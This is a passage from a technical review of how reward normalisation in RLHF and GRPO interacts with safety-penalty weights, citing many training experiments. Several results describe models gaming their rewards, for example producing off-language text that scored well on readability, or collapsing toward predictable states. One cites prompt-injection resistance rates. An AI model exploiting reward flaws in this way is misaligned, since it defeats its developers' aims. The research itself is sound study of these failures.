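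The KL coefficient stayed at 0.0001 in every round. If the reward scale did change, the same coefficient constrained the language model more strongly in some rounds than in others. The researchers partly avoided this problem by comparing gold scores at equal distances from the starting model. Such a comparison doesn't help a developer with a fixed λ, because the safety penalty acts during training and its strength can't be restored afterward.

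None of these experiments compares successive production reward models on the same prompts and answers, and none trains a language model under a fixed safety penalty while the reward scale changes. Production retrains often change the data, the base network and the seed together, so the 8% spread between seeds is probably a poor estimate of how much the scale moves between production models. A laboratory could measure that movement by keeping a few hundred prompts with fixed answers, scoring them with each reward model it deploys, and reporting the margins separately for dangerous, borderline and ordinary requests.

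## Normalising with reference or running statistics

A developer can convert each reward model's scores to standard units instead of correcting λ after every retrain. The conversion subtracts a typical score, usually divides by a measure of spread, and sometimes passes the result through a curve that flattens at the ends.

### Subtracting a mean or a reference reward

The simplest version subtracts the average score μ over all prompts and answers, giving r − μ. If retraining adds the same constant to every reward, μ rises by that constant and the difference stays the same. This doesn't help when each prompt gets its own offset b(x). To remove those offsets, the developer subtracts the reward of a reference answer to the same prompt:

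r(x, y) − r(x, y_ref).

Reference normalisation subtracts the reward of a reference answer to the same prompt x. The reference is usually an answer sampled from the starting model, and some methods average the rewards of several. If the reward changes from r to a·r + b(x), the offset b(x) cancels, but the difference is still multiplied by a.

Subtracting the reference answer's reward does not change the strength of an ordinary penalty, because offsets already cancel between answers to the same prompt. It does protect a penalty with a threshold from shifts in offset, provided the developer measures the threshold from the reference. But if the new reward model overrates the reference answer, every other answer to that prompt looks worse by the same amount.

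### Dividing by a spread

Standardising also divides by the standard deviation s of the scores:

z = (r − μ) / s.

If a retrain multiplies every reward by a, and both reward models score the same answers, s is also multiplied by a and the factor cancels. In the invented dangerous-request example, the unsafe answer led the refusal by 2.0, with λ = 3 and β = 0.5. If s was 2, then in standardised units the lead is 1.0, λ is 1.5 and β is 0.25. A retrain that multiplies rewards by 1.6 raises both the raw lead and s to 3.2, so the standardised lead is still 1.0 and neither λ nor β needs to change. But a single divisor, like a single corrected λ, can't fix a scale that has stretched unevenly or restore a ranking that the retrain changed.

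Prompt offsets can also enter s and make calibration worse. Suppose scores for the same prompt have a standard deviation of 1.0, and the prompts' averages have a standard deviation of 2.0. The standard deviation of all the scores together is √(1² + 2²), or 2.24. Now suppose a retrain leaves every margin unchanged but reduces the standard deviation of the prompts' averages to 1.0. The overall standard deviation falls to 1.41, so dividing by it makes every normalised margin 1.58 times as large as before. The normalisation alone has produced almost exactly the stretch that defeated the penalty in the invented example. Subtracting a reference reward, or the prompt's own average, before measuring the spread avoids this.

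Developers need to subtract the penalty after dividing the reward by s. If they compute (r − λc − μ)/s, the division scales reward and penalty together, so their ratio still depends on the raw reward scale. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses this order for a length penalty in its training procedure, subtracting 0.01 points for each token beyond 300 before reshaping the reward. A 400-token answer loses one raw point, which matters less if the next reward model spreads its scores more widely, whatever reshaping follows. This does no great harm with a length penalty, but standardising would not protect a safety penalty subtracted at the same stage from changes in the reward scale.

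### Frozen and running statistics

A developer can compute μ and s once for each reward model, on prompts and answers kept out of training, and hold them fixed for the whole run. Alternatively, the developer can update them continually from the language model's current answers. Running statistics need no calibration set, and they keep the rewards in a steady range, which suits algorithms such as PPO that train a second network, the critic, to predict rewards. But a running s depends on the answers as well as the reward model, so it can change even when the reward model stays the same.

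The table continues the example with λ fixed at 1.5 and β at 0.25 in standardised units. Every row uses the same reward model, and only the spread of the current answers differs. The medical question is the earlier one about safe doses, where the helpful answer scores 1.5 higher than a refusal and has a violation of 0.3.

| Running spread s | What λ is worth in raw points | Factor on the odds of the unsafe answer | Factor on the odds of the helpful medical answer |
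|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 6.0 | 0.02 | 0.74 |
| 2.0 (start of training) | 3.0 | 0.14 | 3.3 |
| 1.33 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 15 |
| 1.0 | 1.5 | 7.4 | 67 |

Training often makes a model's answers more alike, which can narrow the spread of their scores. Once the spread has fallen by a third, the penalty only just cancels the unsafe answer's lead, and if the spread falls further, training favours the unsafe answer. The penalty could even weaken itself, because unsafe answers that score well add to the spread, so removing them lowers s and with it the raw value of λ.

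Improvement can push the other way. If the developer computes s over the whole run so far, a rising average counts as spread. Suppose half the recorded scores centre on 0 and half on 4, each half with a standard deviation of 2. The combined standard deviation is 2.83, so a penalty that was worth 3 points is now worth 4.2. Min–max scaling, another of the methods that Fu and colleagues tested, has a similar weakness. It computes

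(r − r_min) / (r_max − r_min)

from the lowest and highest rewards seen so far. That range can only widen, so a fixed penalty can only get stronger, and a single freak score can widen it for good.

Running statistics do much less harm when they divide the reward, the safety penalty and the KL term by the same number, because their proportions stay the same and only the size of the training steps changes. A developer can therefore standardise the reward with frozen statistics, subtract the penalty, and then divide the total by a running statistic.

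Frozen statistics have their own sources of error. If scores are roughly normal, one answer to each of 512 prompts estimates s with a standard error of about 3%, which is small compared with the 8% spread between seeds in Lin and colleagues' reward models. A bigger risk is changing the answers along with the reward model. If the developer samples new calibration answers from a newer language model, s again reflects both changes. Keeping the answers fixed avoids this and makes calibration a simple case of estimating a conversion from common items. However, the fixed answers become less typical as the language model improves, and a factor that fits them may fit newer answers less well.

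### Frozen calibration in a helpfulness–safety experiment

Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) combined frozen calibration with a shared divisor in an experiment in *ORPG*. They trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on about 51,000 instructions, using one network to score helpfulness and another to score harmlessness. Before training, they used 512 held-out prompts to estimate fixed statistics for calibrating both scores. During training, they centred each score across the answers to the same prompt, then divided both by a single number, the current spread of their sum. Because the divisor is shared, it can't change the relative weight of helpfulness and harmlessness. They also switched off the KL term, so the changing divisor couldn't alter the effective KL weight β.

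The calibrated scores had equal weights, but the final trade-off also depends on how ORPG, the method the paper is named after, combines the objectives. It computes a separate gradient, or direction in which to change the network, for each objective. When the two gradients broadly agree, it partly evens out their lengths before adding them, so that the longer one dominates less. When they conflict, it removes the part of each that opposes the other.

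Over three test sets, the method averaged 5.589 for usefulness and 6.904 for harmlessness. The best scores from rival methods were 5.174 for usefulness and 6.458 for harmlessness. Simply adding the two gradients instead, with the same calibration and centring, gave 5.193 and 6.695. Most of the gain in usefulness therefore came from how the method combines gradients. No run left out the frozen calibration, so its separate contribution is unknown.

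The experiment also did not test what happens when a reward model is retrained. Fang and colleagues repeated each run with three seeds, but the seeds changed only the language model's training, and the helpfulness and harmlessness models stayed the same. Those two models also produced the final test scores, so some of the gains could come from exploiting their mistakes. A direct test of retraining would swap in a retrained helpfulness model, recompute the statistics on the same 512 prompts, keep the equal weights and compare how often the language model gives unsafe answers.

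Fixed units do make the training record easier to read. Over the last 20 of 100 steps, ORPG averaged 1.522 for usefulness and 2.005 for harmlessness on the calibrated scale, compared with 1.157 and 1.458 for GDPO, a competing method. Under a running mean, both averages would stay near zero however much the model had improved.

### Restraining the scale while the reward model trains

Some researchers have tried to stop the scale from wandering in the first place, by changing the loss that trains the reward model. An early approach adds a charge k(r_w² + r_l²) for every pair, where r_w and r_l are the rewards of the chosen and rejected answers. Fu and colleagues trace it to *Safe RLHF*. Plain Bradley–Terry training has no best margin for a pair where one answer always wins, and this charge supplies one. With the two rewards placed symmetrically around zero, the push from the comparison balances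 the charge when

1 / (1 + exp(m)) = k·m,

where m is the margin. For k = 0.005, the value Fu and colleagues used, m settles at about 3.9. Doubling k lowers it only to about 3.4. A pair that annotators decide 88% of the time moves much less, from 2.0 to about 1.9. The charge therefore limits the inflated margins of one-sided pairs and barely touches contested ones. It fixes the scale only if training runs long enough to reach the balance, however, and reward models usually train for a single pass.

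*Prior Constraints-based Reward Model Training for Aligning Large Language Models* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2024) directly addressed the scale problem, on the premise that ordinary training lets reward scores grow without control. The method limits the score margin between each pair of answers according to their relative length and similarity, on the reasoning that near-identical answers shouldn't get very different scores. Zhou and colleagues evaluated the resulting reward models by their agreement with human rankings and by the quality of the language models trained with them.

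Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) later proposed batch sum-to-zero regularisation (BSR) in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*. They traced the growth of margins to the network's internal representations of the answers. The margin between two answers is the product of the length of the final layer's weight vector, the distance between the two representations, and a term for the angle between the weight vector and the difference between the representations. Across four seeds per model, the weight vector's length stayed close to its initial value of one, while the distance between representations grew and became more variable during training. Resetting or freezing the final layer would therefore do little to steady the scale.

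BSR adds the square of the average reward in each training batch to the loss. Under this formula, the penalty pushes every reward in the batch in the same direction by the same amount, so it has no direct effect on margins. The penalty is zero for rewards of 1 and −1, and also for rewards of 10 and −10. The paper also gives a gradient proportional to each answer's own reward, which would restrain the spread, but that gradient belongs to a penalty on the squares of individual rewards. Lin and colleagues found that BSR barely lowered the average margin, which fits the formula better than the gradient. *BaseReward* (2025), which describes a reward model for images and text, tried a related penalty that centres each pair's rewards on zero, but left it out of the standard recipe.

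Hong and colleagues also tried losses that treat the scale very differently. One divides each margin by √(r_w² + r_l²), so multiplying every reward by ten leaves the loss unchanged and the data don't determine the scale. It did worse than plain Bradley–Terry in every test. Another, a hinge loss, stops pushing a pair's rewards apart once their margin reaches a number the developer chooses, which is closer to setting the unit by hand. It sometimes beat plain Bradley–Terry on answers from unfamiliar models.

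NormBT, from Xie, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When Distance Distracts*, addresses a different flaw. A pair with distant representations produces a large training update even when the reward model already ranks it correctly, and a pair with close representations produces a small one even when the ranking is wrong. NormBT multiplies each pair's loss by

μ_t / ‖h_w − h_l‖,

where the denominator is the distance between the two representations and μ_t is a running average of that distance. The average keeps typical weights near one as representations spread out during a run. This is what the paper means by stabilising "scale drift", and it concerns the size of training updates. The reward model's output has no fixed unit afterwards. With plentiful data, the best margin for any one pair is the same log-odds as before, because multiplying a loss by a constant doesn't move its minimum.

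Both newer methods improved some results, but their tests looked at other qualities than a stable scale:

- On RM-Bench, a public test of reward models, BSR's strongest setting raised accuracy on hard pairs from 47.8% to 55.7% and lowered it on easy pairs from 88.4% to 81.9%, leaving the overall figure almost unchanged. A language model trained with a milder setting gave answers about 39% shorter than with a plain reward model, and had a slightly higher win rate.
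- Xie and colleagues trained five seeds with NormBT and five with plain Bradley–Terry. NormBT's average accuracy on RewardBench was 1.5 points higher, and 5.2 points higher on reasoning. The ten models would have made a good test of scale, but the paper gives only their accuracy.

Lin and colleagues' measurements from three seeds do not suggest that NormBT makes it easier to keep the same λ. A developer who adopts either loss for its accuracy should still measure the scale of each new reward model.

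### Squashing the reward

The remaining operation passes the centred reward through a curve with a ceiling. Fu and colleagues call their version Preference As Reward (PAR). It samples M reference answers from the starting model and computes

r_PAR = average over references of σ(r − r_ref), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

This is the Bradley–Terry formula again, so r_PAR is the reward model's estimate of the probability that the answer would beat a reference, and it lies between 0 and 1. The default was ten references per prompt, but one worked about as well.

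The ceiling limits how much quality can outweigh a violation. No answer can lead another by more than 1, so a penalty of 1 or more, subtracted after the sigmoid, puts an unsafe answer below every safe one however wide the reward scale becomes. The ceiling also makes a smaller penalty less sensitive to changes in scale. For the dangerous request, with the refusal as the reference, the refusal scores 0.5 and the unsafe answer scores σ(2.0) = 0.88, a lead of 0.38. Setting λ to 0.571 and β to 0.095 restores the original factor of 0.14. If a retrain then multiplies raw margins by 1.6, the lead rises only to 0.46 and the factor to 0.31. The trained model then complies about 7% of the time, compared with 27% under the unsquashed reward.

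The input scale still matters because it determines where the sigmoid flattens. Two answers that score 2 and 4 points above the reference are 0.10 apart after the sigmoid. Stretching the raw rewards by a factor of 1.6 moves them to 3.2 and 6.4 and shrinks the gap to 0.04. So the retrain that made the penalty too weak near the reference makes it too strong further up, and no single new λ corrects both. Dividing the centred reward by a frozen spread before applying the sigmoid would remove a common scale change, but PAR does not do this.

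If a reward margin is the log-odds of a preference, it needs no rescaling, because σ(r − r_ref) is already a true probability. Fu and colleagues checked this using a stronger language model, DeepSeek-V3, as judge. The predicted probabilities matched its verdicts well up to about 0.8, a margin of 1.4, but became unreliable above that. Treating margins as log-odds therefore seems sound for answers that score near the reference, but poor for the high-scoring answers that training favours.

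Placing the penalty inside the sigmoid removes the protection. The one-point length penalty on a 400-token answer is subtracted before the sigmoid, so it lowers the final reward by 0.23 for an answer that scores the same as the reference, but by only 0.01 for one that scores five points higher. A safety penalty applied there would have the least effect on the unsafe answers with the highest raw rewards, and a large enough raw reward would still outweigh it.

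*Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) uses an earlier transform, log σ(r − r_ref), which has an upper limit but no lower one. In the version that Fu and colleagues tested, r_ref is the estimated 85th percentile of the reference answers' rewards. The result levels off at 0 far above the reference, and far below it falls by about one point for every point of raw reward. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues designed the transform for combining several rewards, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. Adding two of these logarithms gives the logarithm of a product of probabilities, so an answer scores well only if it is good on both counts. An answer level with the helpfulness reference can gain at most 0.69 by becoming more helpful, but falling from the harmlessness reference to four points below it lowers the total by 3.3. If retraining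 halved the harmlessness scale, the same fall would lower the total by only 1.4, though that is still more than greater helpfulness could offset.

Fu and colleagues compared the transforms by training a two-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model with PPO. The figures are win rates against the starting model, judged by DeepSeek-V3 and adjusted for answer length.

| Treatment of the reward | Win rate after one pass through the data | Win rate at the best checkpoint |
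|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 70.5% |
| Running mean and spread | 0.03% | 69.9% |
| Min–max | 67.0% | 69.0% |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% | 72.2% |
| PAR | 70.8% | 69.4% |

The methods were nearly level at their best checkpoints. PAR's advantage is that the model stayed good for longer, while training on the raw or standardised reward led to collapse. Some of this advantage may come from the KL penalty rather than the shape of the sigmoid. The default KL coefficient was 0.005, and the sigmoid's slope is never more than a quarter, so under PAR that coefficient restrained the model at least as much as 0.02 would have with raw rewards. Under min–max scaling, with raw scores spanning 15 points, the equivalent would have been 0.075. Raising the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 with raw rewards also improved the win rate in the paper's tests. Each transform was tested on one ordinary reward model, so the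 comparison, like the one for ORPG, doesn't show whether a penalty would keep its strength when the reward model is retrained.

### Reward variance and the speed of learning

Changing the spread of the rewards also changes how fast the language model learns. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, studied this through reward variance, the variance of the scores that a reward model gives to a language model's own answers to a prompt. When reward variance is low, the average reward hardly changes as the language model shifts its probabilities between answers, so the training gradient is small. They proved that even a perfectly accurate reward model can lead to very slow learning if its reward variance is low, and that a less accurate one with higher variance can produce a better model in the same time. The variance also depends on the language model,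 so a reward model that works well for training one model may work badly for another.

Dividing rewards by their spread within prompts gives successive reward models similar variance at the start of training, which makes short runs easier to compare. Dividing by the spread across all prompts doesn't guarantee this, because much of that spread may come from prompt offsets that a language model can't learn from. Squashing rewards with a sigmoid cuts the variance most where answers already score well. If all the answers to a prompt score between 0.98 and 0.998 after the sigmoid, their differences in quality produce almost no training signal, while a penalty of 0.571 for a violation is unchanged. On such prompts the language model learns mainly to avoid the penalty. If the cost model wrongly flags some harmless answers, the language model will learn to avoid those too, long before it learns to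 tell a good answer from an adequate one.

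## Normalising within groups of sampled answers

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024, makes normalisation part of the training algorithm. The language model answers each prompt G times. GRPO then turns the total reward R of each answer into an advantage,

A_i = (R_i − mean(R)) / (std(R) + ε),

where the mean and standard deviation cover only that group of answers, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and answers with negative ones less likely, in proportion to the advantage. The group mean takes the place of PPO's critic.

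Subtracting the group mean removes any prompt offset b(x), as subtracting a reference reward does. Dividing by the standard deviation removes any factor that multiplies the total reward, r − λc. If retraining multiplies the quality reward r by 1.6 and the developer raises λ by the same factor, every advantage stays the same. The KL coefficient β can also stay the same, because GRPO usually adds the KL term outside the advantage.

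Like any normalisation applied after the penalty, however, GRPO doesn't correct λ. In the dangerous-request example, the stretch moves the unsafe answer's total from 1.0 below the refusal's to 0.2 above it. If two of eight sampled answers are unsafe and the rest are refusals, the advantage of each unsafe answer goes from −1.73 to +1.73. A lead of 0.2 points has the same effect as a lead of 20, because the group contains only two distinct totals and dividing by the standard deviation fixes the distance between them. Retraining the reward model without correcting λ can therefore reverse the pressure on the unsafe answer without weakening it.

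### How the penalty weight cancels

Suppose all the answers in a group have the same quality reward and differ only in their violations c. The mean total is r − λ·mean(c), and the standard deviation is λσ_c, where σ_c is the standard deviation of the violations. Ignoring ε,

A_i = −λ(c_i − mean(c)) / (λσ_c) = −(c_i − mean(c)) / σ_c.

λ has dropped out, so a weight of 0.01 and a weight of 100 give the same update. Researchers who penalise long answers have run into the same problem. *APR* (2026) describes it for groups where every answer is correct and only length varies, and *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) derives it for a pair of wrong answers.

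Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, give the general formula for the advantage as a weighted sum of normalised quality and normalised violation. The weight on the violation is λσ_c/σ_R, where σ_R is the standard deviation of the total. When quality and violation are uncorrelated, that weight cannot exceed 1. If λ is large enough to make the penalty's spread four times the quality reward's, the weight is 0.97, and doubling λ raises it only to 0.99. The same doubling cuts the weight on quality from 0.24 to 0.12. Past a certain point, then, raising λ mostly weakens the quality signal. λ still affects which answers in a group rank highest, but it has little effect on how strongly the group updates the model compared with groups from other prompts.

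### A yes-or-no violation in a group of eight

The cancellation is easiest to see when c is 1 or 0 and all the answers are equal in quality. If v of eight answers break the rule, each answer that breaks it has an advantage of −√((8 − v)/v), and each safe answer has an advantage of √(v/(8 − v)).

| Violators among eight answers | Advantage of each violator | Advantage of each safe answer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
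| 0 | none present | 0 | none |
| 1 | −2.65 | 0.38 | 3.02 |
| 2 | −1.73 | 0.58 | 2.31 |
| 4 | −1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 7 | −0.38 | 2.65 | 3.02 |
| 8 | 0 | none present | none |

The effective penalty therefore depends on how common violations are. A lone violator stands 2.65 standard deviations below the mean, while each of four violators stands only 1 below it. Much of this difference comes from subtracting the mean, which alone makes the lone violator's advantage 1.75 times as large as that of each of the four. Dividing by the standard deviation adds another factor of 1.51. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) proves that, for yes-or-no rewards in groups of eight, the scaling can vary by at most a factor of 1.51 between groups that give any signal.

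Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that the length of a group's update is proportional to the standard deviation of its rewards, which is √(v(8 − v))/8 when v of the eight answers break the rule. The update is largest when the group splits evenly and zero when all eight answers break the rule or none do. If a model breaks the rule 95% of the time on some prompt, about 66% of its groups contain eight violators, and at 99% the figure is 92%. The penalty has no effect in those groups, so if the quality reward varies, it is the only signal, and training favours whichever unsafe answer is written best. If the model never samples a safe answer to a prompt, the penalty has no effect on that prompt, however large λ is.

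### The Dark Room experiments

In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, Wang (2026) tested the cancellation with a small bonus instead of a penalty. Qwen3 models learned household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulator, and received 10 points for completing a task and 0 for failing. At each step, the model also predicted features of what it would observe next and received a bonus of λ times the change in its prediction score. These bonuses total at most λ over an episode, so with λ = 0.1 they were worth at most 1% of the reward for success.

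The bonus still ruined the training. Each group held four attempts at a task. When all four failed, as often happened, only the bonus and a small penalty for invalid actions varied, and the division amplified them to full strength. The models drifted towards situations they could predict perfectly, which caused more failures and gave the bonus more influence. The four-billion-parameter model ended with perfect predictions and a success rate of about 1%, compared with 49.5% for the same model trained without the bonus.

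Wang repeated the run with λ set to 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1. The amplified advantages reached between 7.2 and 9.1 in size, with no trend as λ increased, and all three runs collapsed to a success rate of 0 or 1%. When Wang kept the bonus but stopped dividing by the standard deviation, the advantages in all-failure groups shrank to about 0.1 and success was 51.6%, compared with 52.6% in the same setting without the bonus. Wang also switched off the division in one run that had already collapsed, but success was still zero at all 11 later checks. Most of these were single runs, but a gap of 50 points is far larger than the differences between seeds among the runs that did not collapse.

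The same algebra applies to a safety penalty. If all the answers to a prompt are about equally good, a penalty that a developer deliberately made small will act at full strength. This is a particular problem with a cost model that gives graded scores, because it might give eight harmless answers violations between 0.02 and 0.04. Those differences may be noise, but after the division they can dominate the update. In one of Wang's controls, random noise with the same variance as the bonus lowered success to 23.4% without causing a full collapse, so amplified noise can do damage even when the model cannot exploit it. A yes-or-no rule check avoids this by giving all eight answers a violation of zero.

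The collapse is less likely to carry over to a yes-or-no penalty. Such a penalty stops varying once the violations stop, whereas Wang's bonus, which rewarded the model for making its surroundings predictable, kept varying between steps as performance fell. None of Wang's baseline runs collapsed, although they included the invalid-action penalty, which was about as small as the bonus and went through the same division. Wang's advantages were also unusually large, because the software normalised over every step of the four attempts, up to 200 values at once. That allows an advantage of about 14, whereas the limit when normalising over eight whole answers is 2.65.

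### When a larger penalty doesn't help

A large penalty has the opposite problem, because its effect can't grow much once it dominates the group's spread. In *TAP*, Dong, Shi and colleagues (2026) studied this in agents that use tools to carry out harmless requests. Acting directly usually works but occasionally causes serious harm, while checking first slightly lowers the reward every time. GRPO made the agents less safe. On the CAPE-Bench benchmark, the share of hazardous episodes in which an eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model caused harm rose from 31% before training to 86% after.

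Dong and colleagues then multiplied the negative rewards by 4 or 8. Most hazardous episodes still ended in a violation, and the agents rarely checked before acting. A lone violator's advantage was already close to its limit of −√(G − 1), so a larger penalty could hardly lower it. In groups without a violation, no penalty applied, and the answers that skipped the check scored slightly higher.

Their method, TAP, standardises the rewards within each group and then gives the worst answers exponentially more weight. This makes rare violations count for much more. With their settings, the lone violator in a group of eight gets an advantage of about −6.9 instead of −2.65, while each of four violators stays near −1. TAP cut the Qwen3 model's harm rate on CAPE-Bench to zero and raised the share of safe tasks it completed from 65% to 95%. On the team's own benchmark, SafeTask, the harm rate only fell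 from 92% to 67%. TAP doesn't restore control over λ, which still cancels when the penalty dominates a group. The extra caution comes from a separate setting for how strongly to weight the worst answers.

### Normalising each reward separately

The cancellation goes away if the developer normalises quality and violation separately and applies λ afterwards:

A_i = z_r − λz_c,

where z_r and z_c are the answer's quality and violation, each measured in standard deviations from its group mean. A retrain that multiplies r by any positive factor leaves z_r unchanged, even if the factor differs from prompt to prompt. This would fix the earlier example in which margins grew on dangerous requests and shrank on medical questions, but not an uneven stretch within one prompt or a changed ranking.

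The drawback is that λ no longer has a fixed meaning in reward points. Consider a group that contains only refusals and one kind of unsafe answer, which scores higher on quality. Quality and violation then rise and fall together, so z_r equals z_c and the advantage is (1 − λ)z_r. Any λ above 1 favours the refusal, however wide the reward scale is. The same is true of the question about medicine doses, where the helpful answer has a violation of only 0.3, because normalisation turns that 0.3 into the same number as a violation of 1. A λ that stops the dangerous answer therefore also discourages the harmless one. Groups with more varied answers would soften this result, but a graded cost score would still lose its information about how serious a violation is.

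One way to avoid this is to normalise only the quality reward. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), which trains caregiver agents, computes normalised advantages from ranks, then replaces the advantage of every violating attempt with a constant, −λ. Because λ isn't normalised, even a group made up entirely of violating attempts gets a clear negative signal, and the size of the penalty doesn't depend on how many of them there are.

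### Tests of separate normalisation

In *MO-GRPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) prove that in ordinary GRPO the reward with the larger spread tends to dominate the advantage. They instead normalise each reward separately and add the results with equal weights. This gives uncorrelated rewards equal influence, and rescaling any one reward doesn't change how the method ranks the answers.

One experiment trained a three-billion-parameter Llama model to translate English into Chinese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. GRPO raised the share of outputs that weren't in Chinese from 14.7% to 68.7%, because such text scored well on readability. Removing only the division by the standard deviation gave 70.7%, and MO-GRPO gave 5.6%. Adding a large penalty for the wrong language reduced GRPO's share to 1.2%, so a yes-or-no penalty can work well when the model often produces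 both answers that incur it and answers that don't.

Equal weights can also hold training back. In an instruction-following test, Ichihara and colleagues combined a reward model with a reward for matching a reference length. GRPO raised a Qwen model's reward score from 5.55 to 5.81, while its length score fell from 0.42 to 0.36. MO-GRPO left both scores almost unchanged, at 5.51 and 0.44. The researchers describe this as the right outcome for conflicting goals, but warn that equal weights may be a poor choice for goals of unequal priority, such as safety and style. When they replaced the group statistics with fixed ones measured in advance, the model still didn't exploit the readability reward. This suggests that sensible relative scales matter more than recomputing them for every group.

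In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) add adjustable weights. After combining the normalised rewards, they also divide by a standard deviation computed over the whole training batch, which keeps the advantages in a steady range without changing their proportions. They averaged five runs each on a task where models learn to call software tools and are rewarded for correct calls and correct format.

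| Qwen2.5 model and method | Average accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| 1.5 billion parameters, GRPO without the division | 29.3% | 0% |
| 1.5 billion parameters, GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |
| 3 billion parameters, GRPO | 39.2% | 81.6% |
| 3 billion parameters, GDPO | 40.9% | 82.2% |

Removing the division fixed the problem in Wang's agents but stopped the smaller model here from learning the format at all. This is probably because the format reward ranges only from 0 to 1, while the correctness reward ranges from −3 to 3. In groups where only the format varies, the division amplifies a small but reliable signal. In Wang's case, the small signal was a bonus that models could exploit.

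λ is an imprecise control even when it is kept outside the normaliser. In a maths task, Liu and colleagues lowered the weight on a length limit from 1 to 0.75 and then 0.5, and the share of overlong answers on one set of competition problems changed by no more than 1.3 percentage points. Only a weight of 0.25 made a clear difference. They attribute this to the length limit being much easier to satisfy than the maths. Refusing may be similarly easy compared with giving a good answer, so halving λ may not reduce refusals by a similar amount.

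Separate normalisation can still amplify an unhelpful signal. Wang tried a GDPO-style version of the prediction bonus with two seeds. Neither run collapsed, but they succeeded on 27.9% and 32.1% of the 140 final test tasks, compared with 42.9% and 40.7% for matching runs without the bonus.

Girgis and colleagues also normalise before weighting, in a system that adjusts λ during training. In a gridworld, a driving benchmark and a maths task, their system stayed within its limits better than one that weighted first, and it performed the tasks as well or better.

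### Normalising by correlation

*CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) keeps the ordinary weighted sum in the numerator and changes only the divisor, to the square root of the sum of all the entries in the rewards' correlation matrix. Each reward that varies adds 1 to that sum for its correlation with itself, so two uncorrelated rewards give a divisor of √2, or about 1.41, whatever their scales.

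If only the penalty varies, the divisor is 1 and the advantage is −λ(c_i − mean(c)), so λ is not cancelled out. But CorrGRPO also keeps the scale of the quality reward. For any one group, it updates the model in the same direction as GRPO and changes only the size of the update. An uncorrected retrain can therefore still make training favour the unsafe answer, and the developer again has to rescale both λ and β.

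Safety penalties can also make this divisor very small. On a dangerous request, answers with higher quality scores often have larger penalties, so the reward and the negative penalty term are negatively correlated. At a correlation of −0.98, the divisor is only 0.2, which makes the advantages seven times as large as they would be without correlation. If the group contains only refusals and one kind of unsafe answer, the correlation is exactly −1 and only the tiny constant ε is left in the divisor. A developer would need to set a minimum for the divisor.

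Hu and colleagues' experiments still show gains from CorrGRPO. In one security task, agents had to do useful work while resisting malicious instructions hidden in tool outputs, with equally weighted yes-or-no rewards for usefulness and security. Attacks on a seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model in the InjecAgent test succeeded 36.2% of the time before training, 13.5% after GRPO and 6.2% after CorrGRPO. On another benchmark, the model's success rate on ordinary tasks fell from 64.8% to 30.0% with GRPO, but only to 59.8% with CorrGRPO. Averaged over four coding benchmarks, a model of the same size solved 51.5% of problems with CorrGRPO, 48.9% with GDPO and 47.3% with GRPO. The security test used two rewards with the same range and didn't include GDPO, so it provides little evidence about which method works better when the scales differ.

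### Noisy rewards and groups of two

Any method that divides rewards by their spread within a group gives groups with nearly equal scores as much influence as groups with clearly different ones. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains why this hurts with Bradley–Terry rewards. It treats each score as a true utility plus noise. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 on two prompts, while the true utilities have a standard deviation of 2.0 on one and 0.2 on the other. After the division, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.24 on the first prompt and 0.93 on the second, where the model learns mostly from noise.

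They tested this on an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, with eight answers per prompt and a learned reward model. Removing the division raised the model's win rate from 48.7% to 52.6% on AlpacaEval, a test of general instruction-following, and from 61.1% to 68.1% on creative-writing prompts. On maths problems with exact right-or-wrong rewards, the division made little difference. Each result comes from one trained model, but the pattern fits the explanation. It is also a reason for caution about separate normalisation, which would give a noisy quality score the same weight against the safety penalty as a reliable one.

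Finely graded scores carry a similar risk. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* studied recommendations scored by the share of people who named them. Dividing by the group's spread could give an item named by one of 40 people as much weight as a unanimous choice. One model's training diverged under this scheme, although another model trained normally once the researchers controlled the length of its lists.

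In a group of two, dividing by the standard deviation leaves only the sign of the difference, as Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*. The better answer gets +1 and the worse one −1, or ±0.71 under the other common formula for the standard deviation, whether their totals differ by 0.01 or by 10. λ therefore has no effect until it is large enough to change which answer has the higher total, and raising it further changes nothing.

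## Test equating applied to reward models

Normalisation redefines a reward's units using whichever answers are available. A developer can instead leave the scores alone, measure how the new reward model's units relate to the old one's, and convert λ and β once. Examination boards do the same kind of conversion when they replace one version of a test with another, so that a mark of 70 means the same this year as last year even if the questions are harder. Testing specialists call this equating and have practised it for about a century. *Principles and Practices of Test Score Equating* (Dorans, Moses and Eignor, 2010) warns that an error in the conversion can affect every examinee's score. An error in a converted λ would likewise affect every prompt where the penalty applies.

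### How examiners make scores comparable

The average mark on a new version of a test, or form, may fall because the questions are harder or because the candidates are weaker. Examiners collect their data in ways that separate these causes. Moses (2025), in *Scaling, Equating, and Linking*, describes the main designs:

- In a single-group design, the same people take both forms, so a difference in ability can't explain a difference in scores.
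- In an equivalent-groups design, chance decides who takes which form. This needs more people for the same precision.
- In a common-item design, different groups take the two forms, but some questions appear on both. Each group's results on these shared questions, which examiners call the anchor, show how far the groups differ in ability. The SAT, the American college admissions test, first used anchors this way in 1941.

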